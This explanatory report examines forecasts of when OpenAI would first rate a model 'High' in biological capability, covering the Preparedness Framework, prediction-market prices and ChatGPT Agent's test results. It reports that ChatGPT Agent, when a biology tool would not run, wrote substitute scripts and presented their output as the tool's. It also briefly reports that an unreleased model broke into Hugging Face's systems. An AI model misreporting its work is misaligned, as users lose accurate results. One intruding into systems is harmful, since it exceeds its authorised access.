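# Manifold markets on when OpenAI would first rate a model "High" in biological capability

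## What does "High" biological capability mean, and how does a market on it work?

Forecasters on the websites Manifold and Metaculus and 421 survey respondents gave odds or dates for when OpenAI would first report an AI model with "High" biological capability. On 17 July 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the threshold.

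"High" is a rating in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and which safeguards each one requires. In biology, it means roughly that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI itself decides whether a model meets that threshold, so people betting on the date are predicting both what AI models can do in biology and how the company will judge and describe its own product.

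### Two versions of the definition

OpenAI has published two versions of the framework, and they define High differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, covers biological capability under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), with a scale running from Low through Medium and High to Critical. In that version, a model is High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector" or if it helps "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, to create a CBRN threat. OpenAI described these thresholds as speculative and expected to refine them.

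Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, removed the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational part, and replaced the CBRN category with Biological and Chemical. A model is now High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that lets them "create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background.

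| Level | Version 1: CBRN | Version 2: Biological and Chemical |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | No such level |
| High | Lets an expert develop a novel threat, or lets someone with basic training create a threat | Lets someone with a basic technical background create a known threat |
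| Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or lets anyone at all create a known one, or completes the whole production cycle without a person | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without a person |

OpenAI dropped two tests in the revision. The first rated a model High if it helped an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat, because OpenAI regarded weak novel threats as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Under version 2, that alone no longer puts a model at any level, since only a "highly dangerous" novel threat counts, and it counts as Critical. The second was the Critical test about untrained people. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a separate list of "Research Categories", which it studies without setting High or Critical thresholds.

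OpenAI's "counterfactual" comparison is between a novice who has the model and a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Help that earlier chatbots could already give therefore still counts toward a new model's rating.

Under version 1, OpenAI also gave each model two scores, one before safeguards (the pre-mitigation score) and one after. It could deploy a model only if the second score was Medium or lower, but the first could be High. In version 2 the label describes capability, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately, so a released model can be labeled High. Readers of an older forecast question about a "High" CBRN rating have to check which score its author meant.

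There is probably no version 3 of the Preparedness Framework yet, although OpenAI is working on one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework because of concerns about cybersecurity, not biology. An upcoming model called Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two weeks later OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists no newer version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the "Frontier Governance Framework", explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. OpenAI wrote there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

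### Who decides, and what High requires

Before deploying a model that the framework covers, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. Each test has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The SAG can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as probing by human experts or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the SAG's recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

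OpenAI describes the determination as a "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, so no single test score decides it. It treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to draw capabilities out. That leaves room for caution, but none of the outcomes OpenAI lists for the SAG quite fits a model that *might* have crossed the threshold, though the list is open-ended. The closest provision is that OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has made a formal determination.

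If a model is rated High in biology, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model, and safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to outsiders. Staff write a report on how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. By "severe harm" OpenAI means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. The SAG then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under the stricter rule for models rated Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

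How binding this is depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis of version 2, argues that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

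The most useful commitment for forecasters is OpenAI's promise to publish its test results in each category and its reasons for deploying whenever it makes a major deployment. If the model is beyond High, OpenAI also promised to describe the safeguards. A High rating on a major release should therefore be publicly documented.

### How Manifold and Metaculus produce a number

Manifold is a prediction market site where people trade mainly in a play currency called mana (Ṁ). Each share in an outcome pays Ṁ1 if that outcome happens and nothing otherwise. If YES shares cost Ṁ0.50 and a trader thinks the true chance is 60%, they expect to make Ṁ0.10 per share, so they buy, which pushes the price up. In general, a trader who believes the probability is *q* expects to gain *q* − *p* on a YES share priced at *p*, and stops wanting to buy when *p* reaches *q*. This is why people read a price of Ṁ0.50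 as a 50% chance.

A market's price is only as reliable as the trading behind it. According to Manifold's FAQ, one person with a modest bet can move the price a long way when a market has little liquidity, the amount of mana available to trade against. Someone also has to notice a wrong price and think it worth correcting.

Anyone can create a market on Manifold, and its creator normally decides how it resolves, using their own judgment where the rules leave room. Moderators overturn a creator's decision only in exceptional cases. A market can also be canceled by resolving it to N/A. Traders then get their mana back, and anyone who had already sold shares at a profit has to return the profit. Only moderators and staff can resolve a market to N/A, and Manifold tells creators not to count on it, but some still include it in their rules. *Which risk categories and concepts will be explicitly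 tracked*, a Manifold market on what OpenAI's framework would contain at the end of 2024, was to resolve to N/A if OpenAI took the document off its website and left it unclear whether the policy still applied.

Metaculus has no trading. Forecasters state their probabilities directly, and Metaculus combines them into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Forecasters earn scores for accuracy instead of payouts. Metaculus also doesn't let authors settle their own questions. Under the rules in its *Question writing*, only the site's administrators can do so, and they normally reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That policy favours questions with an answer somebody can look up, such as whether a company has announced something.

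### A worked example

A Manifold user called Bayesian copied one such question from Metaculus, about AI self-improvement, another category in version 2. High in that category means that a model helps OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* lists ten dates, each with its own price. "Before H2 2026" means before 1 July 2026, and "Before H1 2027" means before 1 January 2027. The prices are therefore cumulative, and subtracting one date's price from the next date's gives the chance traders put on a model first reaching High between those dates. On 13 December 2025 the prices were as follows.

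| Answer | Price | Period added | Implied chance for that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before H1 2026 | 16% | Up to the end of 2025 | 16% |
| Before H2 2026 | 20% | First half of 2026 | 4% |
| Before H1 2027 | 31% | Second half of 2026 | 11% |
| Before H2 2027 | 43% | First half of 2027 | 12% |
| Before H1 2028 | 46% | Second half of 2027 | 3% |
| Before H2 2028 | 59% | First half of 2028 | 13% |
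| Before H1 2029 | 63% | Second half of 2028 | 4% |
| Before H2 2029 | 66% | First half of 2029 | 3% |
| Before H1 2030 | 69% | Second half of 2029 | 3% |
| Before H2 2030 | 72% | First half of 2030 | 3% |

The remaining 28% covers everything later, including never. The market's median date is in the first half of 2028, when the price passes 50%. The 45 forecasters on the original question, Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025), arrived at 16 December 2028.

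The Manifold prices are unreliable. Only three people had traded, for a total of Ṁ870, which is less than the Ṁ1,000 every new user gets for free. In the last column, the second half of 2027 is about a quarter as likely as the half-years on either side of it. There is no obvious reason for this, and probably nobody bothered to smooth the prices out. The first row has a bigger problem. A copy of the Manifold page from 13 September 2025 has the same ten prices, so the chance of a High rating before the end of the year was 16% both with three and a half months left and with under three weeks left. That price should have fallen if anyone had been watching.

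The early dates seem to have been wrong. OpenAI rated all three models it released on 9 July 2026 below High in self-improvement, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports their safety tests and risk ratings.

### What a model can do, or what OpenAI says about it

Bayesian's market resolves "As reported by OpenAI", and the Metaculus original also concerns when the company will "first report" the level. Metaculus used the same wording for a companion question on biology. A forecaster could reasonably want to know instead when a model from any developer actually has the capability, whatever that developer says.

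Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, set up a market of that kind. Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first* uses the definitions from version 1, but any developer's model counts, released or not, even if safeguards keep users from accessing the capability. Mowshowitz resolves the market once 90% confident that some model has met one of the definitions. Traders soon asked whether people with a basic education could already create such threats without AI, and whether a correct list of steps would be enough or the novice must also have a realistic way to carry them out. One trader argued that the real obstacle was materials and equipment, not knowledge. An announcement from OpenAI would not necessarily settle these questions about what the definition means.

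A question about announcements is much easier to settle, but the answer may not match the capability. A company may not disclose a rating, or it may describe something that sounds like the threshold without calling it High. On Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*, the creator worried that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic might not make public which risk levels their models had reached. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI agents do three days' work for every day's work its human researchers do. Some readers would call that High in self-improvement, but it would not resolve Bayesian's market, which requires OpenAI to report the rating.

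A company may also report that a model might have a capability before confirming that it does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, and it tightened its security controls in response. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI wrote that Astra "meets" the threshold. Anyone betting on when OpenAI would first report a Critical model would have had to argue over which date counted.

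## What did forecasters expect before July 2025?

Manifold does not appear to have had a market on exactly when OpenAI would first rate a model High in biology. Bayesian copied Metaculus' question about self-improvement to Manifold, but apparently not the companion question about biology. Manifold itself runs *What will be the best score on Cybench by December 31st 2025?*, a copy of a cybersecurity question from a large survey of AI forecasts. The survey also had a question about a High CBRN rating, but Manifold seems not to have copied it. The closest forecasts are therefore from the survey, very small groups of forecasters on Metaculus, and Manifold markets on related questions.

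### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran the survey with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering the data. Every question was optional, so fewer people may have answered the biology question.

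Respondents gave the probability that by 31 December 2025 OpenAI would report an AI system with a pre-mitigation CBRN score of High or above. As in Bayesian's market, a capability would count only if OpenAI reported it.

*How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, reports a median forecast of 30% that CBRN would move up a level in version 1 of the framework. Respondents thought this less likely than a rise in any of the other three categories. They gave persuasion a 40% chance of going from Medium to High, and gave cybersecurity and model autonomy 60% and 65% chances, respectively, of going from Low to Medium.

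The survey measured progress from o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Binksmith and colleagues give that model's CBRN rating as Low, while Epoch AI gives Medium. Medium is correct. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the Safety Advisory Group rated o1-preview Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity, both before and after safeguards. Binksmith and colleagues probably swapped the two categories by accident, since their questions fit the system card. They asked whether each score would exceed o1-preview's, and set the threshold at High for CBRN and Medium for cybersecurity. Respondents were therefore judging the chance of a one-level rise.

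The size of that step is less clear. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI said the model did not enable non-experts to reproduce one, since that takes hands-on laboratory skills. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a critique written a month after the model's launch, objected that a finding about trained experts doesn't show whether the model can also help a novice. If that's right, a forecaster in late 2024 knew the model's rating but not how close it was to the next one.

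AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. One would expect people with these views to overestimate the chance of a High rating, if anything.

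Many of the respondents who explained their numbers argued that inventing truly novel threats would be hard for models. This was a poor reason for a low number, because helping a novice was enough for a High rating. Respondents also didn't expect models to help novices in this way, which Epoch AI considers the bigger mistake.

Epoch AI also suggests that some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk, but gives this little weight because the same argument would apply to every category. This seems to dismiss the argument too quickly, because moving from Medium to High restricted a model's release, unlike moving from Low to Medium. The incentive to avoid a higher rating was therefore strongest for CBRN and persuasion, the two categories for which respondents gave the lowest odds.

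### The same question on Metaculus

The survey's organizers posted the same question on Metaculus on 4 December 2024, as *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024). Few people answered it. Metaculus' *Harvard's AI Safety Student Team* shows that a second group, who answered a copy of the question on that team's page, gave far higher forecasts than anyone else.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Number | High in CBRN by 31 December 2025 |
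|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest survey | 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 | Up to 421 | 30% |
| Metaculus, main question | 22 January 2025 | 6 | 27% (range 15–40%) |
| Metaculus, Harvard page | Closed by 22 February 2025 | 10 | 65% |
| Metaculus, main question | 8 July 2025 | 9 | 40% (range 25–65%) |

The CBRN question behind the Harvard figure was probably open only from 9 to 17 February 2025, the dates Metaculus lists for a companion question about persuasion in the same set. It had certainly closed by 22 February, three days before OpenAI first warned that its models were nearly at High. The latest official rating at the time was for o3-mini, which OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* also put at Medium.

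The Harvard group predicted a top score of 72.5% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the survey's median was 40%. But it gave a 41% chance of a High rating in persuasion, almost the same as the survey, so general bullishness doesn't explain its 65% for CBRN. Either the group had some reason to single out CBRN, or its ten members happened to produce a high number. None of them left a comment on the question.

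Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025), a companion to the question Bayesian copied, is about dates and provides even less evidence. It opened on 1 July 2025, sixteen days before the designation, and drew one forecaster, who expected High on 14 April 2026 and Critical on 16 August 2027. Those dates come from copies of the page made in October and November 2025, so the forecaster may have entered them on or after 17 July. If they date from early July, they roughly agree with the 40% in the table, since a median date in April 2026 implies a chance below 50% of High by the end of 2025.

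### What Manifold's traders were betting on

Mowshowitz's market on which High threshold any developer's model would reach first had 47 traders, far more than the Metaculus questions. On 12 July 2025, five days before the designation, Manifold showed these prices:

| Outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Machine-learning work that is a significant step toward self-improvement | 23% |
| Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 19% |
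| Letting an undergraduate who has taken an introductory course create a known CBRN threat | 17% |
| Finding and developing high-value cyberattacks on hardened targets without a person | 15% |
| Enabling a novel CBRN threat | 7% |
| Carrying out a cyberattack on a hardened target from a detailed strategy | 4% |
| No threshold known to be reached by 1 January 2030 | 15% |

Only one outcome can win, so the 17% is the chance traders gave to novice help coming *first*, rather than the chance that AI would soon help novices. A trader could be sure that a model would help novices in 2026 and still not buy, if they thought a model would pass the persuasion test in 2025. The two CBRN outcomes together stood at 24%. Traders gave an 85% chance that some model would reach some threshold before 2030, so if that happened, the chance that a CBRN threshold came first was 24/85, or about 28%.

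The price also depended on what counts as creating a threat, which traders disputed. One trader was sure that existing chatbots, without their restrictions, could already advise on making a certain old and fairly simple chemical weapon. Mowshowitz replied that this would presumably not count. He promised to interpret the phrase as Anthropic meant it, and to ask Anthropic if necessary, although the definition comes from OpenAI. The trader who saw materials and equipment as the real obstacle cited John Aristotle Phillips, who designed an atomic bomb on paper as a Princeton undergraduate in the 1970s. A third trader wanted a practical test in which an expert produces a novel threat and then says it would have been impossible without the model.

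The odds depend heavily on which reading applies. If correct instructions are enough, some model may have met the definition before the market opened, and Mowshowitz had said that GPT-4 or another existing model could then qualify. If somebody has to produce a weapon, the public might never learn that a model could help. The 17% reflects both traders' views about AI and their guesses about which reading Mowshowitz would choose.

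Three other Manifold markets came closer to the biological question in some respects, and all three had higher prices.

The first market concerned an end-to-end plan for producing bioweapons. It was based on Senate testimony by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, who warned that AI might fill in "all the missing pieces" for large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. On 14 April 2025, the market had 20 traders and the probability of such a plan by the end of 2026 was 64%. A high-level plan without the important details would not count, but internal tests of an unreleased model would. The market's creator considered this threshold roughly equivalent to OpenAI's High rating for CBRN.

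The traders' 64% was for a deadline a year later than the survey's 30%. On 14 April, there were 626 days left until the end of 2026 and 261 until the end of 2025. If the chance of the event was the same every day, a 64% chance by the end of 2026 implies a chance of 1 − 0.36^(261/626), or about 35%, by the end of 2025, which is close to the survey's 30%.

Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* was to resolve YES if a new study found that a language model made pandemic agents far easier to access, and N/A if nobody published such a study. "Access" meant a plan that experts judged workable. The study had to be similar to two from early 2024, in which OpenAI and the research organization RAND each compared people who had a language model with people who didn't, and found no statistically significant advantage. The market stood at 63% on 5 April 2025, with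 ten traders. One argued that o1-preview might already have met the bar. In OpenAI's tests, biologists preferred its answers to those of human experts 72% of the time on accuracy. The trader also pointed out that this was evidence of help to experts, and that evidence about non-experts might come within a year.

On 19 June 2025, the third market, Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk*, stood at 57% for 1 January 2026. Its creator planned to resolve it using the leading developers' reports, unless those seemed untrustworthy. But the full question also covered sophisticated cyberattacks and other severe harm, so it could have resolved YES for reasons unrelated to biology. Only four people had traded, for a total of Ṁ147.

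### What OpenAI and Anthropic had announced

Between February and June 2025, forecasters received four pieces of public evidence, and one of them pointed the other way.

On 25 February OpenAI published its *Deep research System Card* (2025), a safety report on an agent that carries out long investigations on the internet. The report lists the agent's CBRN rating as Medium. But Binksmith and colleagues quote OpenAI as also writing that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. OpenAI expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future".

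On 16 April, OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2 of the framework. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the Safety Advisory Group determined that neither reached High in any category. An early version of o3 already powered deep research, so it's not very surprising that the finished model also fell below High. Still, anyone who had taken "near future" to mean the next major release had to lower their odds.

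In May, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to its new model Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is for models that reach a capability threshold called CBRN-3, which is close to OpenAI's High. Anthropic did not announce that Claude Opus 4 had reached CBRN-3. It activated ASL-3 because it could not rule this out, according to the background text of Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4*. *AI and Biological Risk*, a later forecasting analysis, reports that Anthropic had found that people with the model did 2.53 times as well as people without it.

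Anthropic's decision showed that a leading company might act when its tests could no longer rule out that a model helps novices. Until then, the natural way to forecast the date of OpenAI's first High rating was to estimate when tests would show that a model does help them. A company can lose the ability to rule out this help months before it can confirm it, especially if good tests on novices are slow and expensive.

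On 18 June, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High and was putting safeguards in place for them. The next day, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives had told Axios they expected this soon. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some of the successors to o3 to reach that level. Neither OpenAI nor Heidecke gave a date.

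### Did the forecasts move enough?

The forecast on Metaculus' main question rose from 27% on 22 January to 40% on 8 July, even though the time left had fallen from 343 days to 176. If the daily chance of a High rating had stayed at its January level, the forecast should have dropped to 1 − 0.73^(176/343), or about 15%. A forecast of 40% implied a daily chance roughly three times as high as in January.

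The update was fairly large and in a sensible direction, but 40% still looks too low, even without knowing what happened nine days later. OpenAI had just said publicly that it expected upcoming models to reach High. Companies' forecasts about their own products can be wrong, as they often are with release dates, but OpenAI also controlled the rating and was already preparing the safeguards that High would require. Anthropic had shown that uncertainty alone could be enough. With almost six months left, the odds should probably have been better than even.

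Two decent arguments support the lower number. First, OpenAI had said something similar in February and then rated its next major models below High. Second, "upcoming" could easily have meant 2026, the year the lone forecaster on the date question expected.

The other possible explanation is the question's wording. Forecasters were giving odds on a pre-mitigation CBRN score, but OpenAI had stopped using both the score and the category in April. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to be unable to resolve the survey's CBRN question. A Metaculus forecaster who was confident about the model but feared that an administrator would read the question strictly might reasonably have stayed at 40%. With nine forecasters, the change could also have come from three newcomers with higher numbers, without anyone changing their mind.

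Manifold's prices show no sign of a response to news. In Mowshowitz's market, all seven prices were the same on 1 July and 12 July, and by then Anthropic's decision and OpenAI's warning were both public. Novice help was still in third place, behind persuasion, a category OpenAI had dropped from its framework in April. The prices were still the same on 19 April 2026, and the total amount traded had apparently not changed either. The market on end-to-end bioweapon plans also showed no change, with 64%, 20 traders and Ṁ7,800 on 30 October 2025, exactly as in April. Probably nobody was trading, so these prices reflect what some people thought at an earlier date and can't be used to judge how forecasters reacted to the news of spring 2025.

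### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collected some evidence on whether specialists would have done better than these groups. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, it recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, including "superforecasters", who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

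The participants first estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI models had gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% a year. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models, together with mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids, would bring the risk back close to the original estimate.

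The institute also asked when models would gain these capabilities, and the participants' forecasts were far too late. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, an overview of the study, experts and superforecasters expected the capabilities no earlier than 2030. Testing with the biosecurity organization SecureBio indicated that models already had some of them. OpenAI's o3, which the company had rated below High, was one of the models that exceeded the forecasts within months.

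Epoch AI sees the survey's 30% as part of the same pattern, in which people underestimate how much AI can help with biology. The comparison is partly fair, because a group that expected this level of skill in 2030 would hardly have put the chance of a High rating by the end of 2025 above 30%. Expertise in biology therefore probably wouldn't have improved the survey's forecast. But the institute's question was about test scores, and a model can do very well at troubleshooting questions without enabling a novice to finish the work in a lab. OpenAI's o3 is an example of that gap, since the company still rated it below High.

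## Why did OpenAI treat ChatGPT Agent as High?

Three months after rating o3 below High, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a model from the same family, as High. ChatGPT Agent combined deep research with Operator, an earlier OpenAI product that clicks and types on websites. It also had a terminal for running code, and users could connect it to services such as Gmail. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), suggests asking it to analyze three competitors and make slides about them.

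The new model was especially good at finding information. It scored 68.9% on BrowseComp, a test of locating obscure information online, 17.4 percentage points above deep research. Most of the improvement over o3 that outside testers saw in biology also came from better searching.

### The cumulative argument

OpenAI's reasons take up one paragraph of OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and they go roughly like this:

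1. Earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, as OpenAI had been warning since February.
2. ChatGPT Agent was a little better than those models.
3. Each recent gain looks minor by itself, but several of them together can carry a model across the threshold.
4. OpenAI should therefore apply the safeguards for High now, without waiting for definitive evidence.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss the crossing of a threshold. Suppose the threshold were 100 on some scale, and four successive models scored 94, 97, 99 and 101. Each would be only slightly better than the last, but the fourth would cross the threshold. The baseline for High is the tools available in 2021, not the previous model, so a small gain over o3 doesn't show that a model is below the threshold.

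The Safety Advisory Group recommended that OpenAI "treat this release as High". It did not report a finding that the model had reached High.

### What the tests found

OpenAI ran its main biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do.

| Test | Human scores for comparison | ChatGPT Agent's result |
|---|---|---|
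| 108 open-ended questions about errors in laboratory protocols | Median expert 42%, expert consensus 54% | Highest of the models, but below 42% |
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images | Average 40% | No better than earlier models, which all scored above 40% |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up through experience | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%, expert consensus 80% | Above 63% but not above 80%, like the other models |
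| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | Above 20% for every stage, as was o3 with browsing |

None of these results shows a clear jump. The virology test was no longer useful for separating worrying models from harmless ones, since even the much older GPT-4o beat the human average. The experts on the protocol test were 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. In April, OpenAI had reported that o3 with browsing scored 43%, above their median, and had still rated it below High. OpenAI later lowered that score after removing more answers that the model might have found online, but on the figures published at the time, o3 had beaten the median expert and ChatGPT Agent had not. Treating only ChatGPT Agent as High isn't necessarily inconsistent, because OpenAI judges all the evidence together, but no test score required that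 decision.

SecureBio, which OpenAI invited to test the model, found more of a difference. Eight of its staff concluded that ChatGPT Agent was better than o3 on tasks where searching helped, and about as good where it didn't help much. On 25 virology questions it did about as well as o3, getting the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. It did worse on two other question sets, but the product seems to have changed during testing and begun answering after about 15 seconds of thought, so those scores are weak evidence of its ability.

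The best evidence of a gain came from World-Class Biology, a set of extremely hard questions written by experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten that depend on a thorough literature search and that o3 usually gets wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered 4 correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. If ChatGPT Agent were no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would get at least 4 right about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but ten questions chosen partly because o3 usually gets them wrong can't show how much better ChatGPT Agent was at biology in general.

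Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours probing the model. They found that it cited sources more accurately than earlier models and could handle several parts of a complicated request at once. SecureBio thought the ability to gather and analyze many sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The model was less impressive with specialist software. When it couldn't get a biological design tool to run, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

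OpenAI separately asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with the helpful-only version. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. It came close to a subject-matter expert on knowledge and troubleshooting questions but was weaker at carrying out actions with tools. The experts thought it could help users substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience.

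They were less worried about beginners. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and the judgment to spot bad advice, and the model got enough details wrong that even a semi-experienced person would lose months of work and thousands of dollars. But they thought a resourceful, persistent novice could be a real threat. This evidence relates most closely to the definition of High, and it is mixed.

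Another group, from the national-security contractor Signature Science, tested whether the model could help design a new biological threat, which is relevant to the Critical rating rather than High. They found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources.

### Why the scores don't measure help to a novice

To benefit from a model's answers, a novice has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong and then do the work by hand. OpenAI's question sets test the model alone and don't compare novices who use it with novices who don't.

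OpenAI knew about the problem. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, which describes OpenAI's earlier experiment with GPT-4, includes the design principle that testers should measure risk as improvement over existing resources. OpenAI's August 2025 paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, called the protocol and tacit-knowledge tests "proxy evaluations".

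The protocol test is a particularly indirect proxy. Its writers put errors into published protocols and ask the model to fix them, but *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) points out that someone planning an attack could look up the correct version. The paper argues that a low score on tests like these is reassuring, but a high score is ambiguous.

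Web browsing makes high scores even harder to interpret, because a model that can search may find the answer to a test question instead of working it out. OpenAI calls this contamination. Even an online discussion with a few hints can raise the score. OpenAI had said in February that it was addressing this by blocking websites that contain answers and writing tests that it never publishes. The tacit-knowledge questions are unpublished, but the protocol questions adapt a public dataset.

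But browsing also adds some real capability. Although finding an answer key wouldn't help an attacker, finding the one obscure paper that solves a practical problem might, and SecureBio's literature questions test that skill. Search engines already existed in 2021, so this counts toward High only if the novice wouldn't have found the paper without the model's help.

OpenAI ran one experiment on people without a biology background. Contractors trained in other sciences took two one-hour quizzes about known biological threats, one using ordinary web resources and the other using ChatGPT Agent.

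| Quiz | Without ChatGPT Agent | With ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First threat | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Second threat | 37.8% | 36.9% |

OpenAI had designed the study to detect only a large effect, of at least 0.6 standard deviations, and found none, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. More importantly, the contractors used a version with safeguards, so the result shows how little help got past the safeguards. It doesn't show what the model could have done without them, so it can't settle whether the model itself was High.

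Better evidence about models of that period came in February 2026 from two trials with different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had novices answer hard biology questions and do design work on a computer, some for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models, including o3, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts also took four of the tests without AI, and novices with AI did better than them on three.

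The second trial took place in a real laboratory and had been running for three weeks when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with or without AI models for eight weeks. The models, which again included o3, ran without safety classifiers. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. Experts and superforecasters in a companion study had predicted 27% and 12%, so this time forecasters greatly overestimated the models.

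AI may still have helped somewhat. People who had it generally got further through the individual steps, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Their range, 0.74 to 2.62, is also consistent with no benefit. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The two results are compatible if models are much better at supplying information than at getting a beginner through laboratory work. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares ways of defining such thresholds, describes the same gap. Neither trial settles how ChatGPT Agent should be rated, because neither study lists it among its models. It's also unclear what result would have been enough, because OpenAI's definition requires "meaningful" help without giving a number. People could reasonably disagree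 about whether a 1.4-fold improvement is meaningful.

### Does the argument justify the decision?

Safeguards can be justified even if the model probably can't give a novice meaningful help. They are worth having when the probability that it can, multiplied by the expected harm they would prevent if it can, is greater than their downsides, including the harmless questions they block. Since OpenAI is trying to prevent events that kill thousands of people, that harm could be very large, and a probability of 10% might be enough. The probability would have to be close to 100% to say that the model has crossed the threshold.

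Ho and Berg had reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic a month earlier. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but thought the company was largely right to take precautions because it couldn't rule this out.

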